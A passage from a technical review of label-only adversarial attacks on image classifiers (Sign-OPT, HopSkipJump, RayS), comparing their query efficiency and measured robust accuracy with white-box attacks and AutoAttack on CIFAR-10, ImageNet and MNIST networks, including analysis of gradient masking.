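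1. Draw Q = 200 random directions u_q and use one query on each to find its sign s_q.
2. Average the signed directions, (1/Q) · Σ s_q u_q, to estimate the gradient of g. Turn w the opposite way, using a few more queries to choose the step length.
3. Run a binary search along the new w to find its g(w).

Sign-OPT's average has the same form as HopSkipJump's direction estimate, so its accuracy follows the same formula. With 200 probes, the average's cosine with the true gradient is about 0.20 on CIFAR-10 and 0.03 on ImageNet. Sign-OPT chooses its initial direction w as the best of 100 random directions, which takes at least 100 queries. A budget of 1,000 queries therefore covers at most four 200-probe updates.

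Cheng and colleagues prove a bound on the expected length of the gradient of g, which is zero at a minimum. After T updates in d dimensions, the bound is on the order of √(d/T) + d/√Q, provided that g is smooth, its gradient is bounded and the estimation noise is symmetric with a single peak. Only the first term shrinks as the attack runs, so with Q fixed at 200 the bound doesn't guarantee that the attack gets arbitrarily close to a minimum. In their experiments, however, Q affected the attack's speed but not the final distance it reached.

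A variant called SVM-OPT uses the same 200 signs to find the shortest vector that agrees with all of them by a fixed margin. This should give a better gradient estimate, but SVM-OPT and Sign-OPT performed almost identically.

### Sign-OPT's distances in ℓ2

Cheng and colleagues attacked 100 correctly classified images from each dataset. Their CIFAR-10 network was a small convolutional one with 82.5% clean accuracy, and their ImageNet network was a 50-layer ResNet with 76.15%. They attacked only standard networks, so the paper has no results for adversarial training. The table also gives the measured robust accuracy, calculated from each success rate.

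| Network and ℓ2 limit | Attack and queries | Distance | Success rate | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | Sign-OPT, 4,000 | 0.26 | 73% | 22% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | Sign-OPT, 8,000 | 0.16 | 90% | 8% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | Sign-OPT, 12,000 | 0.13 | 95% | 4% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | Carlini and Wagner (white-box) | 0.25 | 85% | 12% |
| ImageNet, 3.0 | Sign-OPT, 4,000 | 23.19 | 8% | 70% |
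| ImageNet, 3.0 | Sign-OPT, 30,000 | 2.99 | 50% | 38% |
| ImageNet, 3.0 | Sign-OPT, 160,000 | 1.21 | 90% | 8% |
| ImageNet, 3.0 | Carlini and Wagner (white-box) | 1.51 | 80% | 15% |

Cheng and colleagues label the distances as averages but discuss them as medians. They appear to be medians, because one distance is 2.99 and the success rate at a distance of 3.0 is 50%.

On CIFAR-10, Sign-OPT did better than the white-box attack within 8,000 queries. On ImageNet, 4,000 queries barely reduced accuracy, and 30,000 left it at half the clean figure. The Carlini and Wagner result is a poor reference here, because DeepFool had already found misclassified images much closer to the originals on a 50-layer ResNet. A better attack would therefore remove nearly all of the 70% accuracy. OPT and Boundary Attack did worse than Sign-OPT on the same ImageNet network, with success rates of 14% and 17% after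 30,000 queries.

Whether Sign-OPT beats HopSkipJump depends on the query budget. When Cheng and colleagues compared them on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump was slightly faster at first, but Sign-OPT caught up and sometimes ended closer to the original image. Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern on ViT, an ImageNet transformer, using a version of Sign-OPT with orthogonal probes. This version's mean ℓ2 distance from the original was 51.1 after 1,000 queries, compared with 37.8 for HopSkipJump. The distances were 8.6 and 9.0 after 5,000 queries, and 4.6 and 5.6 after 10,000.

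The same attack's results also differed greatly between standard networks. After 10,000 queries, its mean distance was 4.8 on a 101-layer ResNet and 9.9 on a Swin transformer. These means do not show whether the boundary is further from the images on the Swin transformer or the attack approaches it more slowly.

### Flipping signs in blocks

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) abandoned gradient estimation and searched only directions whose entries are all +1 or −1. Moving in such a direction changes every colour value by the same amount, up or down. If the loss were linear, the most damaging change within an ℓ∞ limit would be of this kind, with each sign matching the gradient's. Earlier experiments had also found that PGD usually ends at such a change. The restriction is a heuristic, because the boundary may be curved and the nearest misclassified image may lie in another direction.

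The restriction leaves 2^3,072 directions on CIFAR-10, far too many to try at random. A random one has a cosine of 0.1 or more with a given gradient about once in 67 million draws, if the gradient is spread over many pixels. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, give a much looser bound, under which some 15 trillion draws are enough for an even chance of finding one. RayS instead keeps the best direction found so far and improves it step by step:

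1. Reverse the signs in one block of the best direction to get a candidate.
2. Submit the image that lies along the candidate at the best distance so far, r_best. If the original label comes back, drop the candidate.
3. If the network misclassifies the image, run a binary search between 0 and r_best to find the boundary along the candidate. Make the candidate the new best direction if its distance is smaller.

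Step 2 reduces the number of queries RayS needs, since most reversals don't help and rejecting one takes a single query instead of a full binary search. The check can occasionally reject a good candidate, because a ray may pass through a small misclassified region and return to the original class before reaching r_best.

The binary search keeps the outer half of the interval if the midpoint still gets the original label, because the boundary is then further out, and the inner half otherwise. It returns the outer end of the final interval, which the network always misclassifies. The paper's pseudocode has the two branches swapped, so anyone who followed it literally would end up at one end of the original interval instead of at the boundary.

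The paper measures r after dividing each direction by its ℓ2 length. All ±1 directions have the same ℓ2 length, √d, so the direction with the smallest ℓ2 distance also has the smallest ℓ∞ distance.

The blocks get smaller as the attack proceeds. Stage 0 reverses the whole direction, stage 1 each half, and stage s each of 2^s equal blocks. Reversing a block can often correct many signs at once because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. The query budget is the only setting to tune. Chen and Gu prove that a version that reverses one entry at a time eventually reaches a direction that no single reversal can improve, though reversing several entries at once might still improve it.

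Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) point out in *ADBA* that RayS is still inefficient because it locates the boundary to a precision of about 0.001 even early in the run, when every distance is well above the limit and a rough comparison would be enough.

### What 1,000 queries can search

RayS checks each block at least once, so stages 0 to 8 take at least 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 256 = 511 queries. Stage 9 adds at least 512 more, for a total of at least 1,023. RayS therefore cannot finish stage 9 within 1,000 queries, even without any binary searches.

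On CIFAR-10, a block holds 3,072/256 = 12 colour values at stage 8 and six at stage 9. With 1,000 queries, RayS never reverses fewer than six values at a time. It may well stop before reaching blocks of six, because its binary searches also use queries. If each search takes ten queries, about 49 searches use up the queries left after stage 8, and the attack ends with blocks of 12. RayS needs at least 2,047 checks to finish the blocks of three values, and it tests single values only after that.

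The search is much coarser on ImageNet, where a stage 8 block holds 588 values. If the program stores each colour channel row by row, as is usual, a block is a strip more than two and a half rows high in one channel. With 1,000 queries, RayS can only choose a pattern of thin horizontal stripes. The gradient varies on a far finer scale. Liu and colleagues found that in convolutional networks, among the largest 2% of gradient entries, runs of entries with the same sign were on average about one value long.

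Striped patterns are nevertheless enough for most images on a standard network. Liu and colleagues ran RayS on 200 ImageNet images against a 50-layer ResNet, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. RayS starts in a direction that brightens the whole picture evenly, and along it the average distance to the boundary on this kind of network was 0.518, about ten times the limit. After 1,000 queries, RayS had found a misclassified version within the limit for 89.5% of the images, and after 5,000 it had done so for all of them. Liu and colleagues cite earlier findings that an attack can succeed more than 70% of the time by matching the gradient's signs on only the 20% to 30% of entries where the gradient is largest.

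### RayS against Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump

Chen and Gu compared RayS with three earlier hard-label attacks on standard networks. For each dataset, they drew 1,000 test images that the network classified correctly. They allowed each attack up to 10,000 queries per image and stopped it once the change to the image was within the ℓ∞ limit. Each cell gives the success rate and, in brackets, the median number of queries over the successful attacks.

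| Network and ℓ∞ limit | OPT | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.3 | 20.9% (2,617) | 62.8% (3,187.5) | 91.2% (154) | 100.0% (47) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 31.0% (1,531) | 60.1% (1,649) | 99.7% (714) | 99.8% (343.5) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 0.05 | 14.2% (655.5) | 36.0% (2,434) | 19.9% (183) | 99.8% (296) |
| ImageNet, Inception V3, 0.05 | 21.9% (1,674) | 39.9% (1,625) | 23.7% (362) | 98.9% (370) |

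White-box PGD broke every image on the first three networks and Inception V3, so any accuracy left under the label-only attacks comes from their failure to find adversarial examples that exist. The CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 82.5%, and its measured robust accuracy was 0.2% under both RayS and HopSkipJump but 33% under Sign-OPT. ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 76.2%, and its measured robust accuracy was 0.2% under RayS, 49% under Sign-OPT and 61% under HopSkipJump. The ImageNet perturbation limit of 0.05 is about three times the usual 4/255, which makes all of these attacks easier.

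Chen and Gu attribute Sign-OPT's weak results to a mismatch of norms, since Sign-OPT looks for a change with a small ℓ2 length while this test sets an ℓ∞ limit. In the ℓ2 tests, its median distance on CIFAR-10 was 0.16 after 8,000 queries. If a change of that length were spread evenly, it would alter each colour value by 0.003, far less than the limit of 0.031. But the change exceeds the limit if one colour value accounts for as little as 4% of the squared length.

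Sign-OPT also leaves most of the permitted change unused. Moving every colour value by the full 0.031 gives an ℓ2 length more than ten times that median, so an attack that minimises ℓ2 length moves away from such changes. The 60.1% success rate is therefore a poor guide to how well Sign-OPT works in its own norm, ℓ2. On a CIFAR-10 network with the same clean accuracy, it succeeded on 90% of images within an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 using 8,000 queries. RayS was designed only for untargeted ℓ∞ attacks and is poorly suited to ℓ2 limits. Its changes stay within 0.5 in ℓ2 only if they alter each colour value by no more than 0.009.

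HopSkipJump has an ℓ∞ version, so the mismatch does not explain its 19.9% success rate on ResNet-50. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright had reported a median ℓ∞ distance of 0.017 after 5,000 queries on a 50-layer ResNet, which implies a success rate well above 50% at a limit of 0.05. Liu and colleagues also found low rates, between 20% and 23% at budgets of 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 queries. The rate stayed flat as the budget grew fivefold, which suggests that the runs stalled. In the original paper, the distances kept falling up to 20,000 queries. The implementation or its settings may be responsible, but neither later paper resolves the discrepancy.

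Boundary Attack's results also vary between papers. On a 50-layer ResNet, its median ℓ2 distance was 2.71 after 20,000 queries in the HopSkipJump paper but 17.40 after 30,000 in the Sign-OPT paper. The 19.9% is therefore weak evidence about HopSkipJump, and a robust accuracy of 61% based on it would be a badly misleading measure of the network's robustness.

### Query counts that leave out the failures

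On ResNet-50, RayS broke 99.8% of the images and HopSkipJump broke 19.9%. HopSkipJump has the lowest median query count, at 183 against 296 for RayS, but each median includes only the images that the attack broke. HopSkipJump had broken about 10% of all the images by 183 queries, and RayS had broken about 50% by 296. Counting each failure as the full 10,000 queries gives an average of about 8,200 queries per image for HopSkipJump and 590 for RayS.

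Chen and Gu warn that average query counts can mislead when attacks succeed on different images. On handwritten digits, OPT's successful attacks took fewer queries on average than Sign-OPT's, but only because OPT succeeded on just the most vulnerable fifth of the images. Sign-OPT also succeeded on harder images, which raised its average.

The median query count over successful attacks also depends on the query budget, even when the attack stays the same. When Liu and colleagues ran RayS on ResNet-50, the median was 57 queries with a budget of 100, 174 with a budget of 500 and 263 with a budget of 5,000. The success rates were 25%, 70.5% and 100%. A larger budget lets the attack succeed on harder images, which take more queries and so raise the median.

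When nearly every attack succeeds, the median query count describes the whole set of images. RayS needed a median of 343.5 queries on CIFAR-10, so about half of the correctly classified images were still unbroken after 344. With that budget, the network's measured robust accuracy would be about 41%, even though PGD broke every image Chen and Gu tested.

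## Two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks under 40,000 label queries

Any accuracy that a standard network keeps under a label-only attack at the usual limits is almost entirely due to the attack stopping early, but on an adversarially trained network some of it reflects real robustness. To estimate how much, we can use results from Chen and Gu, who ran Sign-OPT, HopSkipJump and RayS alongside white-box attacks on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks in 2020. Two of their networks use well-established methods, TRADES and the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues. The next section covers three newer defences from the same paper, which gave quite different results.

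Both networks are WideResNets, residual networks with unusually wide layers. Madry-style training uses the min-max objective given earlier, whereas TRADES minimises

L( f_θ(x), y ) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of D( f_θ(x), f_θ(x + δ) )

where D measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are and β sets the weight of the penalty. The inner search ignores the correct class. It looks for the change that moves the network's output furthest from its output on the clean image.

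Chen and Gu drew 1,000 images at random from the test set and allowed up to 40,000 queries per image, four times their budget for standard networks. They limited each perturbation to an ℓ∞ norm of 0.031. They counted images the network misclassified before any attack as errors, so their figures are already robust accuracies.

Their white-box attacks were PGD with the cross-entropy loss and PGD with the CW loss. They call the second "CW", but it differs from the distance-minimising Carlini and Wagner attack in the earlier comparisons. They also ran two score-based attacks, Square Attack and SignHunter, which uses the scores to estimate the sign of each gradient entry. Each gap in the table is the difference, in points, from the lowest white-box accuracy on that network.

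| Attack | What it sees | Madry-style: accuracy | Gap | TRADES: accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | – | 87.4% | – | 85.4% | – |
| Sign-OPT | Labels | 85.1% | 34.5 | 84.0% | 28.7 |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | 76.8% | 26.2 | 71.6% | 16.3 |
| RayS | Labels | 54.0% | 3.4 | 57.3% | 2.0 |
| Square Attack | Scores | 52.7% | 2.1 | 56.1% | 0.8 |
| SignHunter | Scores | 50.9% | 0.3 | 56.1% | 0.8 |
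| PGD, 100 steps | Weights | 50.6% | 0 | 56.3% | 1.0 |
| PGD with CW loss, 100 steps | Weights | 51.5% | 0.9 | 55.3% | 0 |

The white-box figures had nearly settled for these two attacks. Going from 20 steps to 100 lowered them by at most half a point.

### The choice of attack matters more than the budget

The Madry-style network keeps 85% accuracy under one label-only attack and 54% under another, with the same query budget and images, so a claim that a network "withstands 40,000 label queries" means very little unless it names the attack.

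The Madry-style network classifies 874 of the 1,000 images correctly. Of these, Sign-OPT broke 23, HopSkipJump 106, RayS 334 and PGD 368. The TRADES network classifies 854 correctly, of which Sign-OPT broke 14, HopSkipJump 138, RayS 281 and PGD with the CW loss 301. Using only predicted labels, RayS broke more than 90% as many images as the best white-box attack on each network.

Sign-OPT is again at a disadvantage because it minimises the ℓ2 length of the perturbation, while the test limits its ℓ∞ length. This mismatch can't fully explain why it succeeded on under 3% of images here, because it succeeded on 60% against a standard CIFAR-10 network with the same mismatch and a quarter as many queries allowed. HopSkipJump has an ℓ∞ version and succeeded on 99.7% of images against that standard network, so a faulty implementation is a less likely explanation for its result here than for its odd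 ImageNet results.

HopSkipJump also ranks the two networks in the wrong order. The Madry-style network is 5.2 points more accurate than the TRADES network under HopSkipJump but 4.7 points less accurate under the best white-box attacks. Sign-OPT reverses the order too, by a smaller margin, and RayS gets it right. HopSkipJump reverses the order because it falls much further short of the best white-box attack on the Madry-style network. It broke only 29% as many images as that attack there, compared with 46% as many on the TRADES network.

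The score-based rows suggest that a service gains little protection by hiding its probabilities when the query budget is this large. RayS is 3.1 points above the better score-based attack on the Madry-style network and 1.2 points above both on the TRADES network.

### What 1,000 images can settle

An accuracy p measured on n randomly chosen images has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For the 54.0% accuracy under RayS on 1,000 images, this is 1.6 points, so a run on the full test set would probably give between 51% and 57%. For the 85.1% accuracy under Sign-OPT, it is 1.1 points.

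All six gaps for the label-only attacks exceed 1.6 points, though RayS's gap on the TRADES network is only 2.0. The four gaps for Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump are many times larger than any plausible sampling error. The RayS gaps are harder to judge, because 1.6 points is the standard error of one accuracy and a gap is the difference between two. If the two accuracies came from separate samples, the standard error of their difference would be about 2.2 points, and neither RayS gap would be convincing.

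The attacks ran on the same sample, however, which removes much of the noise because a sample with unusually fragile images lowers both accuracies together. Only the images on which the two attacks disagree contribute to the error. If there are m such images, the standard error of the gap is at most √m/1,000. The 2.0-point gap is therefore at least two standard errors if m is no more than 100, and the 3.4-point gap is at least two if m is no more than about 290.

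Chen and Gu don't report m, but AutoAttack's result gives a rough limit for the TRADES network. AutoAttack leaves 53.08% accuracy on what appears to be the same network, only about two points less than PGD with the CW loss. So the sample probably contains only about 20 images that the CW attack missed and RayS could have broken. That puts m at about 60 and the standard error at 0.8 points, so even the smaller RayS gap is probably not due to chance.

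Out of 1,000 images, the best white-box attack broke 34 more than RayS on the Madry-style network and 20 more on the TRADES network, so RayS must have missed adversarial examples that existed for at least that many images. The white-box and score-based attacks differed from one another by one percentage point or less, which is too little to rank them in general.

### Where the RayS curves flatten

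Chen and Gu plot robust accuracy against RayS iterations and report that it stays stable after about 10,000 iterations, but an iteration can take more than one query. In their released code, each iteration tests one block with one query. If that check succeeds and the boundary is near the perturbation limit, a binary search takes about 11 more queries. So 10,000 iterations take at least 10,000 queries, and the budget caps the total at 40,000.

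The number of binary searches varies from image to image, so the curves do not give the accuracy at 500 or 1,000 queries. Chen and Gu tabulate accuracy only for the full budget. A shorter RayS run is the beginning of a longer one, so the Madry-style network's accuracy at any smaller budget lies between 54.0% and its clean accuracy of 87.4%.

The query budget limits how fine the search can be. The table extends the earlier count of block sizes to 10,000 queries. It again leaves out the queries used by binary searches, so real runs progress more slowly than it shows.

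| Queries | Finest blocks reached, at best | Progress at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 12 colour values | 245 of 256 blocks |
| 1,000 | 6 colour values | 489 of 512 blocks |
| 2,000 | 3 colour values | 977 of 1,024 blocks |
| 5,000 | Single values | 1,417 of 3,072 values |
| 10,000 | Single values | Two full passes, and the start of a third |

The curves flatten close to iteration 9,727, probably because the second full pass over single values ends there. The code uses no random numbers, so once no single reversal improves the direction, later passes only repeat the same failed checks.

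A flat curve here means that RayS is stuck, and it may have missed some of the network's errors. On the Madry-style network the curve ends at 54.0%, although PGD had already shown that true robust accuracy on those images was at most 50.6%. More queries would probably not close that gap, but starting RayS from a different direction might, since it could reach a better stopping point. An evaluator who raises the budget until the accuracy stops falling can still overestimate robust accuracy by several points.

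### Average boundary distance

Robust accuracy at one limit doesn't measure how far beyond that limit the surviving images are safe. Chen and Gu therefore also report an average boundary distance, which they define as the average ℓ∞ distance from all test images to their nearest decision boundaries. This improves on the more common average over successful attacks only, which depends on the chosen limit and, for attacks that search within a fixed limit, is usually very close to it.

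The definition refers to the nearest boundary, but an attack can only supply the distance d(x) to the closest misclassified image it found. What Chen and Gu measure is

(1/n) · Σ d(x) ≥ (1/n) · Σ ‖δ*(x)‖

The right-hand side is a property of the network and doesn't change with the attack, but the left-hand side also depends on how well the attack searched.

| Attack | Madry-style network | TRADES network |
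|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 0.202 | 0.196 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.060 | 0.064 |
| RayS | 0.038 | 0.040 |

For the Madry-style network, these are changes of roughly 50, 15 and 10 steps on the 255-step colour scale. The true average is at most RayS's 0.038, so at least four-fifths of Sign-OPT's 0.202 is due to poor searching.

Because the measure is a mean, it also gives a lot of weight to images on which an attack makes little progress. For example, HopSkipJump broke more images on the TRADES network than on the Madry-style one, yet its average distance is larger on the TRADES network, so TRADES looks less robust by accuracy but more robust by distance.

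The average distance also depends on clean accuracy, because the released code normally gives a distance of almost zero to an image that the network misclassifies before any attack. The Madry-style network misclassifies about 13% of the images, and leaving them out would raise its RayS average from 0.038 to about 0.043.

Chen and Gu warn that a lower query limit may make the distance inaccurate. Any such error makes the distance too large, so the network looks more robust than it is. The measure also seems to apply beyond hard-label attacks, although they describe it as valid only for those. FAB, the AutoAttack attack that looks for the nearest misclassified image, could use gradients to compute the same average distance, and would probably get a lower value on these networks.

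### AutoAttack on the published weights

PGD with 100 steps was a reasonable reference in early 2020, but AutoAttack is stronger. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran AutoAttack on the full test set, using the original released weights for the Madry et al. and TRADES networks, and obtained the 44.04% and 53.08% listed earlier.

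The 44.04% figure and RayS's 54.0% belong to different networks, so the ten-point gap between them is not a like-for-like comparison. The leaderboard that accompanies Chen and Gu's code labels the 54.0% network "retrained" and lists the original Madry weights separately, with 50.7% accuracy under RayS. Retraining can easily produce a 3.3-point difference. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* compares two well-known implementations that differ slightly in weight decay, the starting point of the training attack and the handling of batch normalisation. These settings alone can change robust accuracy by 5%.

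On the original Madry weights, the gap between RayS and AutoAttack is 6.7 points. Madry and colleagues had reported 47.04% for this network, 3.0 points above AutoAttack's result. There is no AutoAttack figure for the retrained network. As a rough estimate, if AutoAttack lowered the retrained network's 50.6% by the same 3.0 points, to about 47.6%, RayS's gap would grow from 3.4 to about 6.4 points.

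Both teams probably tested the same TRADES weights. Clean accuracy is 85.4% on Chen and Gu's sample and 84.92% on the full test set, a difference well within sampling error, and both teams list the same previously reported robust accuracy. The network's accuracy is 4.2 points higher under RayS than under AutoAttack, 18.5 points higher under HopSkipJump and 30.9 points higher under Sign-OPT. Perhaps half a point of each gap comes from the sample being slightly easier than the full test set.

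Much of AutoAttack's advantage over a single PGD run comes from attacking each wrong class in turn. The standard version runs its difference-of-logits attack separately towards nine wrong classes, which is all of them on CIFAR-10. On the original Madry weights, the untargeted form of that attack leaves 46.03% accuracy and the targeted form leaves 44.28%. On TRADES, they leave 54.04% and 53.10%. Adding AutoAttack's other three attacks to the targeted form barely lowers accuracy further on either network.

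Square Attack alone, with AutoAttack's budget of 5,000 queries, reduces accuracy to 53.10% on the original Madry weights and 59.43% on TRADES. RayS reduces accuracy further on both networks from predicted labels alone, but it uses up to eight times as many queries.

*AutoAttack*, Croce and Hein's (2020) page for their software, lists results for seven more adversarially trained networks whose clean accuracy matches Chen and Gu's leaderboard to one decimal place, so the same comparison is possible for them. The networks in the table are named after their training methods, except where a network is known by its authors' names.

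| Network | Accuracy under RayS | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Gap | Average distance under RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RST | 64.6% | 59.53% | 5.1 | 0.0465 |
| HYDRA | 62.1% | 57.14% | 5.0 | 0.0450 |
| MART | 62.2% | 56.29% | 5.9 | 0.0439 |
| UAT++ | 62.1% | 56.03% | 6.1 | 0.0426 |
| Pre-training (Hendrycks and colleagues) | 60.1% | 54.92% | 5.2 | 0.0419 |
| Rice and colleagues | 58.6% | 53.42% | 5.2 | 0.0404 |
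| TRADES | 57.3% | 53.08% | 4.2 | 0.0403 |
| Madry, original weights | 50.7% | 44.04% | 6.7 | 0.0344 |
| MMA | 47.7% | 41.44% | 6.3 | 0.0345 |

On all nine networks, RayS with 40,000 queries leaves accuracy 4 to 7 points higher than AutoAttack does. A little of this gap comes from different perturbation limits, since RayS used 0.031 throughout and AutoAttack used 8/255, or 0.0314, on every network except TRADES. On the original Madry weights, accuracy falls by an average of about 1.4 points for each 0.001 added to the limit, so the mismatch accounts for about half a point.

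Because the gap is so steady, RayS ranks the networks almost exactly as AutoAttack does. The two rankings differ only in the order of HYDRA, MART and UAT++, which are within 0.1 points of one another under RayS. Ranking by average distance also gives nearly the same order, reversing only MMA and the original Madry weights, which are nearly tied. The average distance is a sensible way to compare these networks as long as all the distances come from the same attack, even though its absolute value is too high.

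All nine networks date from 2018 to 2020, and newer networks perform better. A network with 60.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, higher than any in the table, ranks only 33rd on RobustBench. The steady gap of 4 to 7 points may not hold for the newer networks.

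## Networks on which label queries found more than gradients did

On the Madry-style and TRADES networks, the best white-box attack succeeded on more images than RayS, HopSkipJump or Sign-OPT. On some other networks, an attack that saw only predicted labels reduced accuracy more than a gradient attack with access to the weights. The gradient attack did worse because it relied on gradients, which in these networks point away from nearby errors or give no useful direction, while a label-only attack does not use them.

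### How gradients become uninformative

A network masks its gradients when nearby errors exist but the gradients are a poor guide to them. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes the local gradient in such cases as not usefully aligned with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. A gradient attack on such a network gets stuck, so the measured accuracy is too high.

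Very large logits are the simplest cause. Let z_i be the logit of class i, p_i its probability and y the correct class. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is

∇L = Σ over i ≠ y of p_i · (∇z_i − ∇z_y)

Every term in the gradient contains the probability of a wrong class. If the correct class's logit is 110 above all the others, each wrong-class probability is at most e^(−110), or about 10^(−48), which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero for every pixel, so PGD has no direction to follow.

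Croce and Hein found that APGD with cross-entropy, a gradient attack, failed almost completely on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. It left 79.67% accuracy, compared with 81.30% on clean images, while AutoAttack left 40.22%. Dividing the logits by a constant restored the gradients and made ordinary PGD much more effective.

Dividing the logits this way does not change which one is largest, so the network's prediction for every image stays the same. With the same random seed, a hard-label attack would submit the same images to both versions and reach the same result. The same is true of any change to the outputs that preserves the top class.

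Defensive distillation masks gradients by training a second network to reproduce the output probabilities of the first. Chen and colleagues ran HopSkipJump on a distilled network for MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, the attack succeeded on 86% of the images with 1,000 queries and 99% with 50,000. Distillation had little effect on the number of queries the attack needed.

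Rounding also masks gradients, because a function that is flat between jumps has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. An attacker who knows about the rounding usually substitutes a smooth function, as with MeanSparse. A label-only attack can still search for the boundary, because labels change at some distance from the image, but rounding can make that boundary harder to follow.

In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018), Schott, Rauber and colleagues tested a small network that first turns every pixel black or white. At an ℓ2 limit of 1.5, Boundary Attack left 84% accuracy, while BIM left 11% when its gradients passed unchanged through the rounding step. Boundary Attack probably did badly because it spreads each random step over all the pixels, and few move far enough to cross the threshold. Label-only attacks are therefore immune to masking that affects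 only the gradients, but not to a defence that also makes the decision boundary more jagged. Random noise inside the classifier also hampers them.

Masking can also arise without rounding or noise. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes networks with an added, fully differentiable denoising stage. They keep about 80% to 90% accuracy under a standard PGD attack, but an attacker can break them completely.

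Removing the perturbation limit is one way to check for gradient masking. If the attacker may replace an image with any other image, accuracy should fall to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a paper on attacks against voting systems, reports a 20-layer ResNet that kept 16% accuracy under an iterative gradient attack with no effective limit. Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump always reduce accuracy to zero in this test, because they start from an image that is already misclassified.

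### HopSkipJump against BIM on handwritten digits

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) adversarially trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They reported that the MNIST network kept more than 89% accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried. The usual ℓ∞ limit on MNIST is 0.3, much larger than on CIFAR-10, because most pixels are nearly black or nearly white and a digit stays legible when its pixels shift by that much.

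Chen and colleagues attacked this network with HopSkipJump and BIM. At a limit of 0.3, HopSkipJump broke 11.0% of the images with 50,000 queries, and BIM broke 7.4%. The measured robust accuracy under HopSkipJump was 87.58%, which implies a clean accuracy of 98.4% and a robust accuracy of about 91.1% under BIM.

If both attacks ran on 1,000 images, as in the paper's other MNIST tests, HopSkipJump succeeded on 36 more images than BIM did. The two attacks could then have disagreed on at most 184 images. The standard error of the gap is therefore at most 1.4 percentage points, which makes chance an unlikely explanation.

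HopSkipJump found more errors than the gradient attack BIM, but BIM was a weak reference. The network's developers had already reduced its accuracy to below 91% with white-box attacks, and Schott and colleagues cite a 2018 attack that reduced it to 88.79%. AutoAttack, among the best attacks available, leaves 88.50% on the full test set. HopSkipJump's 87.58% is lower still, but on 1,000 images its standard error is about one point, so the difference from AutoAttack could easily be chance.

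AutoAttack's separate results suggest that this network masks its gradients slightly. APGD reduced accuracy to 90.57% with either of its two losses, while the gradient-free Square Attack reduced it to 88.56%. The full ensemble reduced accuracy by only 0.06 points more, so of the 10,000 test images, the three gradient attacks together broke six that Square Attack had missed. Across the nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested, Square Attack left the lowest accuracy of the four attacks on eight and tied for lowest on the ninth.

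Chen and colleagues say that HopSkipJump performed comparably to BIM with only 1,000 queries, but give no figure. If "comparably" means a success rate near 7.4%, the network's measured accuracy was about 91%, within three points of AutoAttack's result. A small number of queries can therefore give a nearly correct estimate of an adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack, at least on small images where white-box attacks succeed on only about a tenth of the test set.

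### The same digits network measured in ℓ2

Schott and colleagues found a much larger gap on the same Madry network when they measured changes in ℓ2. The table gives the median distance each attack reached and the network's accuracy under that attack at a limit of 1.5. In the medians, an image the network already misclassified counts as distance zero, and a failed attack counts as infinite distance. The Pointwise Attack, which they introduced, uses only the predicted label. It adds black and white specks until the label changes, then restores as many pixels as it can.

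| Attack | What it sees | Standard network: median, accuracy | Madry network: median, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | Labels | 1.2, 21% | 1.4, 37% |
| Pointwise Attack | Labels | 3.4, 91% | 1.9, 71% |
| BIM, estimated gradients | Scores | 1.1, 37% | 3.4, 88% |
| DeepFool, estimated gradients | Scores | 1.3, 30% | 5.1, 90% |
| BIM | Weights | 1.1, 13% | 4.8, 88% |
| DeepFool | Weights | 1.2, 18% | 9.0, 91% |
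| Best ℓ2 attack on each image | – | 1.1, 8% | 1.4, 35% |

On the standard network, BIM and DeepFool did slightly better than Boundary Attack. On the Madry network, accuracy was 88% under BIM and 37% under Boundary Attack, so BIM overestimated the network's robust accuracy by at least 51 points. Even the Pointwise Attack, which is designed to change as few pixels as possible rather than minimise ℓ2 length, beat every gradient attack on the Madry network.

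According to Schott and colleagues, the original paper reported a median ℓ2 distance above 5 for this network. The true median is at most 1.4, close to the standard network's 1.1.

At the limit of 1.5, BIM did no better when it estimated gradients from the scores, using several step sizes. The loss itself seems to give little indication of where the nearest errors are, because an error in how the software computes gradients cannot fully explain this result.

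As on CIFAR-10, the two norms permit different changes. Moving all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives an ℓ2 length of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4, six times the median that Boundary Attack reached. A change of length 1.4 can instead move eight pixels by about half their range and leave the rest unchanged. Training against ℓ∞ changes makes the network more robust to small shifts across all pixels, but it doesn't include such large changes to a few pixels.

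Schott and colleagues add that rounding the pixels alone gives similar ℓ∞ robustness on MNIST. If the Madry network has learned something like a threshold for each pixel, small changes to the pixels would hardly affect its output and its gradients would be tiny. That would explain why the gradient attacks got stuck. The results fit this explanation but do not prove it.

Gradient attacks find smaller changes when they run longer. In an example from *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* (2018), the Carlini and Wagner attack made the same Madry network classify a 0 as a 5 with a change of ℓ2 length 4.4 after 1,000 iterations and 2.1 after 10,000. Part of the white-box failure on this network therefore came from stopping too early, which also makes label-only figures too high when the query budget is low.

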